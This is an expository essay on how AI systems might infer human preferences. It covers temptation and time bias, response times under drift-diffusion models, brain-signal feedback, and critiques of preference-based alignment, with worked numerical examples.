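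Economists would call Alice naive, because she expects to keep valuing the meals as she does at the start. Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation. She reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

An observer who knows about this bias can infer from Alice's walk that she values the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. If the café's effect on arrival were 6 instead of 4, it would be worth 3.1 at the doughnut shop and she would have kept going. An observer who assumes that people have no time bias has to attribute the walk to random error, or suppose that Alice likes one branch better than the other.

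Beth's beliefs matter too. Suppose her longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have taken that route to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In the second case, her walk suggests a preference for noodles.

In another example, somebody eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, starting from a different place each time. A program that doesn't model time bias infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The program by Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

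This agreement, which Evans and colleagues take as support for their approach, is weak evidence for it. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result does show that people don't simply count visits. Their explanations also depended on what they had seen the walker do before. People who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated temptation highest as an explanation of the later detour. People who hadn't seen those visits more often guessed that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the farther one.

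The program also treats the undiscounted totals, 12 for the café and 4 for the doughnuts, as what Alice really wants, and her discounting as an error. Many people would agree, but this is a normative assumption.

### Mistaken plans and rules of thumb

People also plan badly when they aren't tempted. In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues modelled people who may confuse a goal with a similar one, look only a little way ahead, or slip while carrying out a plan. In one of their tests, a puzzle with gems behind locked doors, a player might use her only key on the wrong door and no longer be able to reach the red gem. A program that assumes nearly perfect planning will infer that she never wanted that gem, while one that allows for short-sighted plans can infer that she wanted it and made a mistake. Their model matched people's guesses about the player's goal better than the alternatives they tested.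 But the player's possible goals were limited to a few known gems, and no such list is available for people's goals in real life.

The weakness of adding biases to a model one at a time is that nobody knows whether the list is complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours a more general principle, resource rationality, according to which many errors come from sensible use of limited time and memory. The paper suggests that this principle might avoid the ambiguity that makes simplicity fail as a guide to people's preferences. It would probably rule out the anti-rational coffee-lover, since carefully working out the best drink and then taking the worst saves no effort. It helps less with Maya, who signed the lease above the nightclub, because she could be resource-rational whether she saved herself the trouble of thinking about noise or simply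 doesn't mind it.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn each person's rules of thumb from their choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their model, a person first edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it or reducing it to a yes or no, and then combines the edited features to compare the patients. For example, some people in an earlier study cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

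This can matter a great deal for cases unlike the training data. Suppose Ben gives a patient 2 points for having dependents, however many, and a standard linear model is trained only on his choices between patients with one dependent and patients with none. The model will learn that each dependent is worth 2 points. It will then give a patient with four dependents a 6-point lead over a patient with one, when Ben would give no lead.

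Cousins and colleagues report that their models predict choices at least as well as earlier models. That makes them useful, but accuracy alone doesn't show that people follow the models' rules, because many different rules can produce the same choices. The models also assume that the order in which two patients appear makes no difference. The researchers present such assumptions partly as a standard for good decisions, and elicitation studies found that people often fall short of it.

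### What a fast choice reveals

Choices show which option a person prefers but very little about how strongly. The time a person takes to choose can help show this. The drift-diffusion model is the account given earlier of slow snack choices, in which evidence builds up at an average rate v until it reaches a threshold B. With B set to 1, the model predicts the following.

| Difference in worth (v) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
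|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

In the bottom two rows, both people nearly always choose the same way, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to tell their preferences apart. But the person with the stronger preference decides about a third faster. In the top two rows, decision times hardly differ, and the choices are more informative than the times.

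There is a neat way to combine the two. Score each choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The average score is then tanh(B × v), and the average time is (B / v) × tanh(B × v). Dividing one by the other gives

average choice / average time = v / B

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this relationship in a program that asks a person a series of questions to find their favourite option. In tests based on each of three existing datasets of real choices and response times, the program made fewer mistakes about the favourite than programs that learn from choices alone. However, the researchers simulated the answers using a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant in the datasets, so the simulated people decided exactly as the method assumes.

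Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to the more complex reward functions used in training AI systems. They show that when a program learns from choices alone, its errors grow exponentially with the strength of people's preferences. In the table's terms, measuring a difference of 3 as precisely as a difference of 2 takes about seven times as many choices, but only about one and a half times as many when response times are included. Their method starts with rough estimates of the rewards and average times, then corrects them so that small errors largely cancel out. They tested it on a large collection of computer-generated images, but again simulated both the choices and the times.

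The strength of preferences also matters when people disagree. Suppose that 40% of people value answer A above answer B by 3, and the other 60% value B above A by 1. About 53% of choices will go to B, even though people value A more on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Response times would reveal this, because the people who favour A take 0.33 on average and the others take 0.76. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a way to estimate the average preference without knowing who gave which answer. It assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. If the people who favour A are merely hastier, the method will overstate how much they care. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a program can't adapt to every new person's preferences from choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle. This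 result also depends on the drift-diffusion model, and on having groups of people with identical preferences.

### Response times outside the simulations

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that each person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than their own slower ones. If Anna answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the program learns a larger difference in value between the options in the first question. It doesn't compare her times with Ben's, so Ben being slower at everything doesn't affect the results. On simulated data, the method needed between 61% and 83% as much data to match a program that learned only from choices.

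Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a set of 227 people's real judgements about text, and found that response times were not a useful signal. They suggest this is because the annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which slowed them down for other reasons. Few other datasets could settle the question, since *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that standard ones do not yet include response times.

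The program's score on a separate test rose by 3 percentage points when it treated a preference as stronger if more of the four annotators shared it. Using the annotators' own statements about strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. But agreement doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an answer. All four may prefer the same answer only slightly, and a group that splits two against two looks undecided even if everyone in it has a strong preference.

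A response time is weaker evidence about a single momentary preference than these averages suggest. When two options are exactly equal and B is 1, the model predicts an average time of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so many choices between equal options are quick. People can also be fast or slow for reasons that the model leaves out. They are quick when they act from habit or reject a flat as soon as they see a huge deposit. Someone asked for the first time about moving to Lisbon will be slow because they have to imagine living there, even if they end up loving the idea. Response times should therefore be most useful for familiar options that people actually compare, which are also the ones they could most easily rate.

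### Brain signals as feedback

When people watch a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, which researchers can detect with electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). In 2010 Iñaki Iturrate, Luis Montesano and Javier Minguez used these responses to train a robot. Volunteers watched it move, a decoder learned to distinguish their reactions to correct and incorrect movements, and a learning program then used the decoded reactions as rewards. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people watch a robot sort objects into two categories. When the system detected an error signal, the robot switched its choice.

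The signal doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose the decoder is right 70% of the time, and the robot gets +1 for a movement that appears correct and −1 for one that appears wrong. A correct movement earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and an incorrect one −0.4, so the robot still learns, but more slowly. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If an unusual but clever movement surprises people and their surprise looks like an error signal, the robot will learn to avoid such movements.

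The volunteers in these experiments knew what the robot was supposed to do, so their responses indicated whether it had met the experimenters' goal, not whether the volunteers cared about that goal. The same limitation applies to some recent work that uses near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen through the scalp. In 2025 Julia Santaniello and colleagues tried to predict from such recordings how well a program was performing at simple games and a robot task. Games are useful for testing the recordings because performance is easy to define, but they are a poor test of whether the method can find out what someone wants.

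*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes the much more ambitious proposal of training large general-purpose AI models partly on human brain data. Donoso argues that everything people write, say or rate comes from their brains, and that brain activity contains information that never reaches their actions. For instance, someone's brain may respond quite differently to two answers they rate the same. Donoso lists valuation among the abilities that might benefit, and suggests saving scarce recordings for the most valuable steps in training. One of the two proposed methods uses brain signals instead of human ratings as the source of reward.

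This is a theoretical paper, with no trained model. Donoso notes that earlier experiments used brain data for tasks such as recognising images and moving robots, and that the approach "remains largely unexplored for high-level cognitive functions". Brains surely do contain more information than behaviour reveals, as the paper assumes. But a program also has to interpret that information, and preference decoders usually learn to do so from choices and ratings, including the errors in them. Recordings would also have to improve on response times, which take almost no effort to collect. A good first test would be whether a recording made while someone compares two imagined outcomes predicts their answer weeks later any better than their first answer and its timing do.

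### One number for every thought

Even if a program correctly found that Anna preferred tea at 8:14 this morning, it would have very little information about what she values. A useful assistant would also need information about how strong the preference is, what it implies about drinks she has never tried, and what to do if she later disagrees with it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of the brain bears on all of these. In a series of posts from 2023, he argues that the brain continually assigns a single number, which he calls valence, to whatever a person is thinking. If the number is positive, the thought persists, and if the thought is a plan, the person tends to carry it out. If the number is negative, the person drops the thought for another. Valence in this sense isn't pleasure, since the thought of going to the dentist may be positive enough to get someone into the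 chair without being enjoyable.

If Byrnes is right, a momentary preference is a difference in valence between two thoughts, and its strength is the size of the difference. Ideas acquire valence through experience, and the valence of a complicated thought depends roughly on the ideas that make it up. This would explain why wording affects preferences so much. "Living by the sea" and "leaving my sister behind" may describe the same move to Lisbon but bring different ideas to mind, so one can be attractive and the other repellent.

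It also means that valence belongs to thoughts, not outcomes. An observer who could read valence perfectly would learn how Anna responds to Lisbon as she imagines it today. The account assumes that the brain uses a common scale, which Hayden and Niv doubt. Much of the account could still hold if they are right, since the brain can compare two thoughts without giving either a number.

### Scorpions and vaccines

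De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a program can work out many of a person's values from their other values. For example, most people have never shown by their behaviour whether they want a scorpion in their bedroom, but an observer can predict that they don't, because they don't want to be stung. The observer can use the same knowledge to predict their reactions to many other things they have never encountered.

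His formula adds what an outcome is worth in itself to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse the person expects things to be with respect to x if o happens than if it doesn't.

Suppose having flu is worth −50 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes a vaccination would lower her risk from 20% to 8%, so its impact is 0.08 × (−50) − 0.20 × (−50) = 6. If the sore arm is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. An observer who knows these values can predict how she would value a nasal spray that doesn't exist yet. If it lowered the risk to 5% with no side effects, it would be worth 7.5.

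De Font-Reaulx points out that a program using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could observe Miriam getting vaccinated and wrongly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then book another appointment after she had become immune, when a further injection would be worth −1.

This is model-based evaluation, except that the observer makes the predictions. It should therefore work best where people judge things by their consequences. The method doesn't require the mind to calculate expected values in a single currency. It is enough that Miriam dislikes flu and thinks the vaccine prevents it. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience gives "overwhelming" support to the single-currency idea, but that is too strong, given the dispute over value signals and the evidence for habits.

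A more serious difficulty is that people leave things out. The formula adds up an outcome's effects on everything a person cares about, but the person's own mental model may include only two of those things. When noise is included, the formula gives a conclusion about Maya's flat that she never reached. That conclusion may be a better guide to where she should live, but it doesn't describe any comparison she made, and it may not predict what she would say if asked. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a related case, in which someone wants to smoke only because they believe it is harmless. A program that replaced their beliefs with accurate ones would infer that they don't want to smoke.

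### Alice in the morning and Alice at the door

Alice preferred the café when she set out and doughnuts when she reached the shop. Both preferences were real in the moment, so it is unclear which one an assistant should act on.

If the assistant chose whichever preference was stronger at the time, it would tend to favour temptation, because discounting shrinks the value of everything that is far away. In the worked example, the café led by 0.39 at the start and the doughnuts by 0.40 at the door. The two preferences are almost equally strong, but discounting had already shrunk the café's lead. Counting how often she held each preference wouldn't be fair either, since the result would depend on how often the assistant asked her near a doughnut shop.

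It could also ask which preference Alice would rather have. If she wishes that doughnuts didn't tempt her, that wish counts in favour of the café. Beth's detour is evidence of the same wish, and it is better evidence than a remark because she walked further to act on it. On Byrnes's account, though, such a wish is the valence of one more thought. "Eating a doughnut" may be attractive to Alice while "being someone who can't walk past a doughnut shop" is not. The second thought isn't automatically more authoritative, since people can be ashamed of good desires because of what others would think. For example, someone brought up to regard rest as laziness may wish that they didn't want a holiday.

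Preferences also change over longer periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between changes that come from learning and changes in what someone values. An assistant could handle the first kind by asking what the person would want if they knew more. But a person may also, for example, take up an art form to become someone who appreciates it, and their later preferences aren't better informed versions of the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only the person's present preferences may hold them back or manipulate them into staying the same, while one that serves their future preferences has to decide which future to bring about.

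### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health, and a bare ranking of two options leaves the reasons out. They propose a three-stage model of decisions in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, puts these evaluations on a common scale where possible, and then decides.

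Sometimes a person can't rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one would risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A person may find neither better, and yet not find them equal. One sign of this is that a slightly higher salary in one country doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the two were exactly balanced. Because the person would take a long time to decide, a program that uses the drift-diffusion model to learn from response times would wrongly infer that they hardly cared which country they ended up in.

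This fits the evidence that people's answers depend on which features a question brings to mind. If an observer recorded those features as well as the answer, Anna's replies about her garden and her commute would look less like contradictions and more like partial accounts of several things she values. But reasons are no easier to observe than preferences, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that an assistant can't learn them just by asking.

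Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that current training methods don't align AI systems with anybody's preferences. In RLHF, annotators usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, so they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a learned reward function can be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, on terms that society would have to agree on, rather than with the user's preferences. Such an assistant would admit its uncertainty about what the user wants. When options were hard to compare, it would help the user understand them and leave the decision open. It would also let the user's values change without steering them, and refuse to help the user harm others.

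Nobody has shown experimentally that this works better than satisfying preferences, and people will disagree about what a good assistant does. Momentary preferences would also still matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would have to learn what each user prefers, because it can't help someone without knowing what they are trying to do. But it wouldn't need to combine all of Alice's preferences into one correct ranking. It could tell her in the morning that the short route passes a doughnut shop where she has stopped before, and let her choose her route. Even then, the assistant would have some influence over the result, because it chose to ask her in the morning.
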